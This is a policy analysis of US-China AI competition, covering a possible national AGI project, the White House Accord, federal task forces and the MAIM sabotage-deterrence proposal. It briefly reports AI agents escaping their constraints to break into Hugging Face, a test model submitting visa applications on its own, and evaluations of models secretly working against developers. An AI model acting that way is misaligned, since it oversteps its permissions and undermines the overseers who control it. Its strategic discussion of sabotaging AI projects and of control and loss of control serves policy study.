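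Large campuses are easy to find in satellite images, and they depend on cooling systems and transformers that can take years to replace. A saboteur who disabled the transformers at a campus like Abilene could idle hundreds of thousands of chips. Spreading the chips across many sites would limit the damage, but it would create more sites to guard and make it harder to train one large model. Chip factories in Arizona are also exposed, but much less than those in Taiwan, which China could blockade without attacking American territory.

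China has little reason to fear better-protected water plants or a second source of chips that the United States already buys from Taiwan. Huge new training campuses are more alarming, particularly alongside a military programme intended to deliver new weapons within hours. American officials add to the alarm by describing their goal as "global dominance" in the Action Plan and "Military AI Dominance" in Hegseth's memorandum. A Chinese analyst could reasonably conclude that the new data centres are meant to achieve that dominance.

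## Who should control the projects: a national project or supervised private companies

Private companies own the leading American models and most of the data centres that run them. They decide what to train, how fast to go and when a model is safe enough to use. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged it to give the government a much larger role by funding a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) quotes this recommendation as a sign of where policy might go. The commission wanted to give the companies long-term contracts and the programme priority access to scarce supplies, but it did not ask the government to seize the companies.

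### Aschenbrenner's case for a national project

Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He imagined AI laboratories and cloud companies working with the government in a joint venture, much as Lockheed Martin builds fighter jets for the Pentagon. A few hundred of the best researchers would move to a secure site.

His first argument is about security, because he doubts that any company can keep out China's best spies on its own. RAND also thinks that the highest security level would probably require government help. But security is a better argument for strict rules than for a takeover, because the government could vet a private laboratory's staff and test its defences without owning it, as it does with weapons makers.

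Aschenbrenner's argument about the chain of command is harder to answer. If superintelligence could overpower armies, whoever gives it orders would have more power than any general. He would rather that person be an elected president, whom Congress and the courts can restrain, than a chief executive with almost no checks on their power.

He also thinks a single project would be safer. When AI research is moving fastest, somebody may have to halt it on weak evidence that a model is deceiving its developers. A company that halts alone loses ground to its competitors, while a single national project would have no American competitor. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks in November 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called that "very substantial" because the leading American companies are seldom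 more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose half of it in six weeks.

Finally, Aschenbrenner expects a government project to make the world more stable, because a government can share the benefits with allies and bargain with Beijing. A company cannot sign a treaty, and without the legal power to stop American development, the president cannot reliably promise that it will stop.

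In early December 2026 the United States still had no such project. The closest in name is the Genesis Mission, which Trump created by order in November 2025. The order calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" (quoted in *The Manhattan Project for AI Is Finally Here*, an investment newsletter from Banyan Hill). It directs the Energy Department to work with national laboratories, universities and AI companies on a shared platform for scientific research, but leaves the companies in charge of their own frontier models. Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed, but so far the government has mostly asked the companies to supervise themselves.

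### Where a national project could lead

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue against an American superintelligence project using a tree of possible outcomes. The outcome depends on whether China disables the project, which country leads if it doesn't, whether the leader keeps control of its AI, and whether the AI produces a superweapon that gives the leader a decisive advantage. They conclude that the typical result is severe escalation and the worst is human extinction.

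They put no probabilities on the branches, so these numbers are illustrative. Suppose China has a 40% chance of disabling the project. If China fails, the United States has an 80% chance of leading. Whichever country leads has a 70% chance of keeping control and, if it does, a 30% chance of getting a superweapon.

| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| China disables the project | 0.4 | 40% |
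| The leader loses control of its AI | 0.6 × 0.3 | 18% |
| The United States gains a decisive advantage | 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.3 | 10% |
| China gains a decisive advantage | 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.3 | 3% |
| The leader keeps control but gets no superweapon | 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7 | 29% |

On these numbers, the project has a one in ten chance of achieving its purpose. The chance that nobody wins, and that the two countries are left with a crisis or a more hostile rivalry, is almost seven in ten.

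The American chance of a decisive advantage depends most on the assumed probability of a superweapon. It falls below 2% if that probability is 5% instead of 30%, and rises to 27% if it is 80%. Raising China's chance of disabling the project from 10% to 80% lowers the American chance from 15% to 3%. Who leads makes little difference, since even a 95% chance of leading gives the United States only a 12% chance of a decisive advantage. A lead of months is very probably too short to disarm a nuclear power, so the low end of the superweapon range seems more realistic unless AI progress speeds up enormously.

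The danger of losing control depends mostly on the assumed chance that the leader keeps control. The risk is 3% if that chance is 95% and 36% if it is 40%.

The tree shows that a national project would be dangerous, but whether to reject it also depends on how dangerous the alternative is. Private companies can lose control of superintelligence too, and China might sabotage them. Suppose that, with companies in charge, China has only a 20% chance of disabling American development, but the leader has a 60% chance of keeping control because the companies are racing each other. The United States then has a 12% chance of a decisive advantage, and the risk of losing control is 32%.

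The national project looks better on that comparison, with a risk of 18%. But more than half of the improvement comes from China stopping the project more often, which is not much of a reason to prefer it. And if haste and secrecy reduced the project's chance of keeping control to 50%, the risk would be 30%, about the same as with the companies. The choice therefore depends heavily on whether the government would be more careful than the companies. A national project might not readily slow down, since Jay Clayton, the official who leads AI policy for Trump, has said that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026).

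### Beijing, the president and the end of competition

Hendrycks and colleagues think a national project would provoke Beijing because it could hardly be kept secret and its purpose would be obvious. Chinese leaders can tell themselves that a private data centre serves office workers, but would find that harder to believe of a military-run site staffed by America's best researchers. Private development may alarm them too, particularly if they expect Washington to take it over once it succeeds, but a national project would remove most of their doubt about US intentions.

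Hastings-Woodhouse wants the leaders of any such project to plan how they would use a decisive advantage without violence, without taking away other countries' sovereignty and without provoking retaliation. She admits that this may be impossible. If it is, she wants them to turn to diplomacy.

The objection that a president could abuse a national project at home is at least as serious. A president who wants to rig an election or crush opponents normally needs the help of thousands of officials, soldiers and analysts, and some will refuse or talk to the press. Capable AI systems could do much of that work and might obey whoever controls them. Aschenbrenner relies on Congress and the courts to prevent abuse, but they would struggle to supervise a secret project that few legislators or judges had clearance to inspect.

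Two episodes from November 2026 show how a president can gain influence without a new law. White House officials asked staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). In the other episode, Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia over an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Trump and Vice President Vance pressed the company's directors to take him back, and the directors did so 11 days after he left (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

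Private ownership leaves more people able to resist the president, though it does not stop him from intervening. Amodei can publish an essay contradicting the White House, and an unhappy researcher can move to another company. Someone who did the same from inside a classified project could lose their clearance or go to prison.

A national project could also end competition among American developers. Hastings-Woodhouse points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the president control the distribution of essential supplies and require companies to accept national defence contracts. If the president used it to reserve the computing power needed for frontier training, no company outside the project could build a leading model, even without formal nationalisation. It is disputed whether Congress or the courts would stop him.

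Merging the American companies into a single project would give developers less reason to cut corners on safety, but they would also lose a source of new ideas and outside criticism. If the project misjudged how well its safety methods work, no rival laboratory could test them on a comparable model. The merger also would not stop the dozens of Chinese developers.

### Safeguards for a centralised project

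Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralise AGI development. She proposes seven safeguards in case it does:

- Technical staff report dangerous abilities to the project's leaders and have protected ways to dissent.
- Both staff and leaders can trigger an emergency pause, and the project cannot enter its next stage without a positive case that it is safe.
- A board of technical experts can approve or veto major steps, such as training a new model or giving one more freedom to act.
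- Internal auditors check how the project manages risk, and a separate team estimates the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint.
- A geopolitics division tracks rival projects and prepares for military threats, stolen model weights and attempts by insiders to seize power.
- A research team develops ways to verify an international agreement.
- The board limits how far AI systems may automate the project's own research.

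For the first of these, staff would report at regular intervals, whenever a model showed an ability on a fixed list, and whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) had grown by a set factor. The choice of factor greatly affects how often they would report. In 2025 OpenAI's policy called for new tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. Over a 64-fold increase, OpenAI would run six rounds of tests, Anthropic three and Google DeepMind two.

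Urgent warnings would travel on a channel modelled on CRITIC, which American intelligence agencies have used since 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff who disagreed with the leadership could stay anonymous by having someone else argue their case.

The board is the most important safeguard against recklessness and abuse of power, and probably the hardest to keep independent. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to make its decisions binding. But that authority would be weak if the president could dismiss members who voted against him, and the courts might not let Congress protect them from dismissal. The board would also be under great pressure to approve the next step if intelligence reports put China only a few weeks behind.

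### The White House Accord

The current US arrangement is much looser. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. The heads of Microsoft, AMD and Palantir attended the meeting but did not sign, nor did Amazon's founder, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

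The companies agreed to four layers of control. First, they monitor their models during training and use, particularly for dangerous skills in hacking, biology and chemistry, and ensure the models do not break into other systems. Second, an internal team checks that the monitoring works. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses it. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

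The last promise about hacking was a response to real incidents. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped their constraints and broken into Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. It has no government-appointed auditor or common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can choose an evaluator and negotiate what the evaluator may see. The signatories did accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

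In one example of outside assessment, OpenAI's agreements of 16 November gave Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to selected internal material. This can include unfinished models, training data and source code. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful attempts.

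Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months. It will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unflattering. However, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the September pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees. This criticism seems right, since OpenAI decides what each evaluator needs to see.

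The six companies met administration officials on 3 December and accepted deadlines, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The companies will only "aim" to have their board committees meet by the January date. The deadlines make it easier to notice when a company breaks a commitment, but they add no penalty for doing so.

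### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a temporary task force to coordinate federal policy on AI. It does no AI research of its own and is not a branch of the military like the Space Force, which Trump had said would be its model. Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff.

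Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the White House's AI task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day term. Counted from that day, the term ends on 12 February 2027, by which time the task force should recommend what role the government ought to have in overseeing AI. It asked the president's science advisers, under David Sacks, to study the risks, and set up committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. According to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, it did not discuss new laws or rules.

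At first, the Super Intelligence Force's leaders warned the companies that "delayed notification" of incidents would "not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

A month later the approach had changed. At a meeting on 12 November, officials advised government agencies to limit companies' legal liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, so that companies would report more of them. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني* attributes this to an unnamed official who spoke to Bloomberg. The advice has some merit because companies that expect lawsuits have a reason to hide their mistakes, but limiting liability also gives them less reason to prevent mistakes. Limiting it only for incidents that a company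 reports promptly would reduce that problem.

The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. It coordinates AI cases across the department and is the main point of contact with Clayton's group. Prosecutors must tell it about new investigations and planned charges when it asks, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. This could make enforcement more consistent, but it gives political appointees earlier notice of cases against companies that the president favours or dislikes.

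### What each of them can compel

Clayton has said the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. The task force has not claimed any power to fine a company or stop it from training a model.

| Body or law | What it can compel | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Nothing in law | A company that breaks it risks only its reputation |
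| External auditor | The access that its contract promises | It cannot order the company to fix anything |
| Board committee | Repairs or delays, if the board gives it the authority | Its members owe their duties to the company |
| Super Intelligence Force | Nothing directly | It depends on other agencies' powers |
| FTC and Justice Department | Documents and testimony, and penalties through the courts | They need a breach of existing law, and usually act after the harm |
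| Commerce Department | Export licences, as with Anthropic's models in June | It has no general power over American use of a model |
| Defense Production Act | Priority for defence contracts, perhaps control of scarce computing power | Its use for a takeover would face a legal challenge |
| Congress | Audits, security standards or a halt to training | It has not passed such a law |

States can also act against AI companies. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A court could impose penalties or order changes, but a lawsuit is a slow way to stop a training run.

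On 30 November, Amodei asked Congress to require risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators inside the companies, and to let the government block the training or release of a dangerous model. Under his proposal, developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. The same day, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

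Sacks dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect big companies because small ones cannot afford to comply with them. Anthropic could pay for an audit more easily than a start-up could. Congress could answer much of that objection by applying the rules only to developers who train with enormous amounts of computing power, though smaller open-weight models can be dangerous too.

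Kupor's objection is about China. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that he told CNBC slowing down would not stop other countries from advancing. A wait of 60 to 90 days could use up a quarter to a half of an American lead of six to eight months, and developers would have to wait again with each new model. The real loss would be smaller because researchers could keep working with older models, and smaller still if China accepted a similar wait.

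A law of this kind would provide most of the advantages of a national project. It could hold every laboratory to the same security standard and let the government order a pause that no company dares to take alone, while leaving several developers to check each other's work. It would also alarm Beijing less than a crash programme. The president would need much the same power to carry out any agreement to stop short of superintelligence. But the executive branch could still use these powers to punish companies it dislikes, so Congress would have to define when the government can order a halt and let a court review the order quickly.

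Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take over in January. They are already reworking the FRONTIER Act to add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build new models, according to Lau and colleagues. But Trump has rejected calls for more regulation and could veto the bill. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Democrats will have 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so they would need 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans to join them.

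## Deterring a bid for dominance by threatening to disable it

An American law can slow American companies but has no force in China. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which in its simplest form needs no treaty, is a proposal to deter both countries from trying to gain dominance by building superintelligence first. Each would remain able to disable the other's most advanced AI projects, and each would expect an attack if it tried.

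Hendrycks and colleagues proposed this form of deterrence in March 2025. In their argument, a government learns that its rival is close to building superintelligence. If the rival keeps control of the system, it may become strong enough to impose its will on everyone else. The system may also escape the rival's control and endanger every country, including those that didn't help build it. Both possibilities threaten the government's survival, so it has good reason to disable the project before the rival succeeds. The rival can foresee this and may decide not to start.

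A US promise to use superintelligence peacefully would do little to reassure other countries, because they could not enforce it once the United States had the power to ignore them. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) adds that even a country's allies would have cause for alarm, since they would also suffer if it lost control of its superintelligence.

The argument also works with the roles reversed. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* considers how the United States might respond if China took the lead and came close to AI that improves itself. Russia may have more reason than either country to attack, because it cannot compete in AI.

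Delaney separates a forecast from advice that some critics have confused with it. The forecast is that great powers will sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence whether or not anyone recommends it. The advice, which could be wrong even if the forecast is right, is that governments should make this standoff more stable because it is safer than an unrestrained race.

### From espionage to wider hostilities

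The threat covers five categories of action, from the mildest to the most dangerous:

1. Espionage, to find out what the rival is building.
2. Covert sabotage of the project.
3. Overt cyberattacks.
4. Physical attacks on AI infrastructure.
5. Wider hostilities, including attacks on targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Strategists call such a sequence an escalation ladder. A government that starts with a mild step gives its rival a chance to stop, and may find that this step is enough. Each further step shows a little more determination. The danger is that the rival retaliates each time and both governments keep escalating.

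Hendrycks and colleagues propose several measures to make the standoff less dangerous:

- Each country says what kind of project it would disable. The main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out all the research needed to build better ones. Ordinary commercial AI would not count.
- Companies build large data centres in remote places, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a war.
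- Neither country hardens its data centres against attack. Nobody can deter a project that nobody can disable, and a rival might treat the fortification itself as the start of a bid for dominance.
- Inspections, perhaps with help from AI, show each country what the other is doing, so that it need not rely on espionage alone.
- Joint off-switches allow the countries to stop a dangerous project without attacking it.

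The authors hope that these measures would eventually make room for a slower, supervised approach to superintelligence.

American companies have not chosen their sites with this in mind. Loudoun County's cluster of data centres, for example, is in the suburbs of Washington, where an attack could look like an attack on the capital.

The advice against hardening also conflicts with the case for protecting models from theft. Delaney writes that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should not want laboratories to reach SL5, the security level meant to stop the most capable states. Better security would hide the projects from China and block its cyberattacks, which might leave physical attack as its only way to stop the projects. But if China can sabotage a laboratory through its network, it can probably steal the laboratory's models too. Hardware limits on outgoing data might avoid part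 of this conflict, because they make model weights harder to steal but don't protect the building that holds them.

### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. The two forms of deterrence are less similar than their names.

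| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What it deters | A nuclear attack | An attempt to gain dominance through superintelligence |
| When the threatened country acts | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What the deterred country stands to lose | Its cities | Its AI project, and more if the conflict widens |
| What has to survive | Enough weapons to retaliate | The ability to disable the rival's project |
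| How visible the trigger is | Nuclear explosions are unmistakable | AI research advances gradually and often in secret |
| Whether the victim must know who attacked | Yes | Not necessarily |
| How long it has to work | Indefinitely | Some years, until countries agree on something more stable |

Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM inverts the logic of MAD. Under MAD, guaranteed retaliation kept the Cold War peace by making a first strike pointless, whereas MAIM requires each country to be ready to strike first.

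Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM relies on pre-emption, and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They say the risk of sabotage can deter a government even if that government would never learn who was responsible. They think critics are wrong to judge MAIM by the requirements of MAD, which has itself worked when its assumptions were strained.

The difference still matters in a false alarm. A country with nuclear submarines at sea can wait to find out whether an attack is real, because it can retaliate afterwards. A country that suspects its rival of automating AI research may think it will lose its only chance to act if it waits. The comparison with Iran isn't reassuring either, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with, and the United States was bombing it again five months after Hendrycks and Khoja published their essay.

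### What would have to go right

For MAIM to stop a US bid for dominance, China has to recognize the threat from the American project in time, be able to disable the project for long enough, and dare to do so. The United States then has to back down.

Delaney groups these steps into three premises. He gives a 70% chance, as an earlier section mentioned, that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that its attacks will delay American AI by at least six months. If that happens, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. His figures imply four possible outcomes:

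| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose its power | 0.3 | 30% |
| China expects to, but does not delay American AI by six months | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28% |
| China causes the delay, and the United States presses on | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 17% |
| China causes the delay, and the United States backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25% |

On these numbers, MAIM has about a one in four chance of working. The 17% chance of a confrontation is more worrying, because China would already have attacked successfully, the United States would have refused to stop, and both governments would have to decide how much further to escalate. This outcome is about two-thirds as likely as MAIM working.

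Even the 25% is not quite deterrence as proposed, since China has to carry out its threat first. In the best case, American leaders would foresee the attack and never begin a bid for dominance. Delaney recognises that a government that expects to back down has less reason to race, and that China has less reason to attack if it expects fierce retaliation.

The three probabilities are one researcher's judgement, and small changes to them add up. MAIM would have an even chance if all three were about 79%, and about a one in eight chance if all three were 50%.

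Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* lists four claims on which the argument relies, the first being that superintelligence leads to world domination. Delaney's first premise requires only that Chinese leaders believe this claim. They might not believe it even if it were true, because many influential people in China doubt that today's kind of AI will ever become superintelligence.

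### Seeing the threat in time

A threat works best if both countries can tell what would trigger it. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary published about a week after MAIM was proposed, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticised the proposal partly because AI has no obvious threshold for acting on the threat. Mazarr has since repeated the criticism, and doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress could ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war.

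MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, explains in more detail why fully automated research makes a poor threshold. MIRI, a research institute that favours an international halt to frontier AI, notes that the article gives his views and not those of the whole institute. By the time AI systems are doing all the research, a rival may have very little time left to act. Before that, a developer can automate a little more each month without ever taking a step that seems to justify an attack. A model trained to write better software also tends to become better at AI research, and even its developers cannot predict by how much. They can improve it further after training, for example by giving it new tools, and a foreign government would have to follow all this from a distance.

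Hendrycks and Khoja give three answers. First, they take Abecassis to be warning that an intelligence recursion might last only days or weeks, and reply that most projections put it at months to years. Second, they say that a threat need not be precise. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying exactly how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has tested the threat by taking down the American power grid. Third, they expect inspections to make earlier and clearer thresholds possible.

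Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a vague threat can deter. But the power grid is an easy case, because everyone notices an outage. Under MAIM, a government would have to respond to something it may not be able to see. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits, makes this its central objection. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but a doctrine of pre-emptive sabotage gives governments more reason to act on poor information.

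Inspections would help, if the countries could agree to them. MIRI considers this circular, because a country needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat, but needs a believable threat to win the inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja expect ordinary spying and the ability to sabotage to provide enough initial leverage. That might work if spies can get into the laboratories, as they probably can today, but it becomes less likely to work as security improves.

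MIRI would move the threshold much earlier, to producing advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. A satellite can photograph a large data centre, but not the research inside it. The threat would then, however, cover a great deal of useful AI as well as the dangerous kind.

So far neither country seems to be looking for a moment to strike. American companies have automated much of their programming without provoking any publicly known Chinese sabotage. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts mostly see the competition as gradual and do not think a moment of profound disadvantage is approaching. He expects superintelligence to come in many small steps and to arrive in some fields long before others, so no single step would justify a war. If he is right, the United States and China need MAIM less and would find it harder to make MAIM work.

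### Disabling a project for long enough

Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier AI depends on billions of dollars' worth of hardware in very large data centres, which are hard to bury because they give off so much heat. Most laboratories have weak security, and a powerful state could interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could protect itself better, but only by spending money and time that it would rather use to stay ahead.

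Mazarr doubts either country could do enough damage. He says neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. MIRI thinks most attacks would only cause a delay, because a developer can restart from a saved copy of its model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In two sets of war games that Abecassis knew of, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, but he had not yet seen them halt AI development. He acknowledges that this is a small sample.

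The delay China needs depends on what it wants to prevent. If its AI is six months behind, stopping American research for six months would remove the lead, however fast that research was going, so China could keep the balance of power without destroying the project. But a six-month delay does little to prevent a loss of control, since either country could still build an uncontrollable system afterward. And if China kept working during the delay, the United States would have a strong reason to sabotage China in turn.

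### The attacks on Amazon's data centres

The first real evidence about attacks on data centres came on 1 March 2026, when Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain during Iran's war with the United States and Israel. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size.

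The attack on the Bahrain data centre seems to have been deliberate. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, quotes Iran's Fars News Agency as saying Iran chose the site to learn how such centres supported "the enemy's military and intelligence activities". The American military runs some of its work, including its use of Anthropic's Claude, on Amazon's cloud. Amazon declined to comment on the claim, and nobody has publicly established whether the attack disrupted any military work.

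The damage lasted much longer than the attack. Amazon reported structural damage, disrupted power and water damage from firefighting, according to Fortune (2026). Two of the three groups of data centres in Amazon's Emirati region went offline. Cloud companies normally keep services running by moving work from a damaged site to another one nearby, but that failed because Iran had hit several sites at once (Christian, 2026, *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*). On 30 April, during a ceasefire, 37 services in the Emirates were still disrupted and Amazon expected recovery to take several more months (Khaleej Times, 2026, *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*).

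Iran therefore showed that a country much weaker than China can disable large data centres for months. Amazon's forecast implies an outage close to or longer than the six months that Delaney counts as success. But the attacks also support his critics, because Amazon told customers to move their work to other regions and use backups to restore whatever they could not reach. An AI developer with spare chips elsewhere could do much the same. China would have to damage many sites at once, and keep damaging them, to stop the largest American companies for half a year.

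The attacks are much weaker evidence of how Washington would respond to China. Iran was already under attack and had little left to lose by hitting an American company, and the data centres were in countries neighbouring Iran, not on American soil. Tom's Hardware reports that Iran hit Amazon's sites several times after the American bombing began in February, so the attacks were part of a war rather than a warning meant to prevent one.

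American AI is more exposed when companies build it abroad. Abu Dhabi is due to host Stargate UAE, which Kahn describes as potentially the largest AI site outside the United States. Chris McGuire, the former White House official who estimated Huawei's chip production, suggested that data centres in the Middle East might need missile defence. Missile defence is a natural response to the attacks, but it is roughly the opposite of leaving data centres unprotected.

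### Would China dare, and would the United States back down?

States already spy on and attack each other's computer networks, so the lower steps of the ladder would not be shocking in the way that bombing another nuclear power's data centres would. Delaney notes that China may have no long-range missiles that the United States could recognise as non-nuclear, so American commanders might mistake a conventional attack for the start of a nuclear one. He thinks attacks on AI would seem less far-fetched if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

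Rehman and colleagues also object that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the country seeking total dominance is the aggressor and the saboteur is defending itself. They expect governments to accept this as they come to understand superintelligence, much as they came to accept MAD, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. Norms may well change, but both countries would have to accept the new ones in time. If only Beijing did, Washington would still regard Chinese sabotage as an attack on the United States.

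Rehman and colleagues' strongest objection is that the threat of sabotage may give a country little reason to abandon its project in advance, since it loses the project either way. Suppose a government values a decisive advantage at ten times the cost of trying for it. If sabotage would wreck the project and do no other harm, trying is worthwhile on average whenever the chance of success is above 10%. AI companies also earn money from their models along the way, which lowers the net cost of trying.

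If failure also leads to a wider conflict, and that conflict would be as bad for the government as a decisive advantage would be good, trying is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above 55%. MAIM therefore deters much more strongly when it threatens more than the AI project. MIRI describes this as a shift from denial, which makes an attempt likely to fail, to punishment, which makes a country regret it. Punishment is more likely to lead to uncontrolled escalation, and it is least believable when the target can retaliate.

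Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful even against a government that refuses to stop. The government learns from each escalation how seriously its rival takes the danger, and it has to spend resources on protecting the project that could have gone into research. They also hope the threat would lead developers to avoid the riskiest methods, especially fully automated research. These are real benefits, but they amount to slowing a determined country down rather than deterring it.

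American leaders might have good reasons to back down. Delaney expects the public to care more about avoiding a nuclear war than about dominating the world, and the president could present a slowdown as a decision about safety. But officials might see backing down as weakness, or think China was bluffing, since it has issued many "final warnings" that came to little. They would be far more willing to stop if China agreed to stop too. If China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead with its own, the United States would probably escalate.

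Each country could also sabotage the other without much thought of deterrence. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* starts by treating the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. If the countries choose only once, both choose sabotage, although their economies would grow fastest if they cooperated. This result supports the forecast that states will sabotage each other, but it does not show that mutual sabotage is desirable. In reality the two governments deal with each other repeatedly, so each can reward the other's restraint or punish sabotage.

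### Protecting the projects instead

Mazarr worries that under MAIM each country would watch the other so anxiously that the result would be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", a phrase from his earlier essay with RAND colleagues. He would have the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI. Since neither would fully trust the promise, the United States would also gather better intelligence, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and make its data centres harder to disable by hiding, dispersing and defending parts of the system. Neither country would gain much from striking early if it could not disable the other's AI in a surprise attack.

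In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want the United States to be able to withstand an attack on its AI. Their strategy is meant to avoid a disaster on the way to AGI and leave American leaders with as many choices as possible afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

Whether hardening is wise depends largely on how fast AI progresses. If superintelligence arrives gradually, China has time to catch up or adapt, and a well-protected American data centre is no great threat to it, so the United States loses little by protecting its projects and gains some safety from a panicked attack. If AI research suddenly becomes ten times faster, a project that China can neither see nor disable is much more alarming. China could still respond with the higher steps of the ladder, against targets other than data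 centres.

Governments have to decide before they know which of these will happen. A reasonable compromise would be to defend data centres against drones, criminals and countries like Iran, without trying to make them survive a determined attack by China. Companies could also build their largest new training sites far from cities and military bases, which would reduce deaths in an attack whether or not the United States adopted MAIM. Neither step would show Beijing what the chips were being used for, so it could still mistake an ordinary training run for a bid for dominance.

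## Published scenarios of how the race ends

Governments have to choose among these measures without knowing how a rival will respond. Kokotajlo's forecasting group, Aschenbrenner, Anthropic and MIRI have each tried to help by publishing at least one step-by-step scenario of how the race might unfold. They disagree about who has to give way and when.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, month by month. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, and his co-authors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people.

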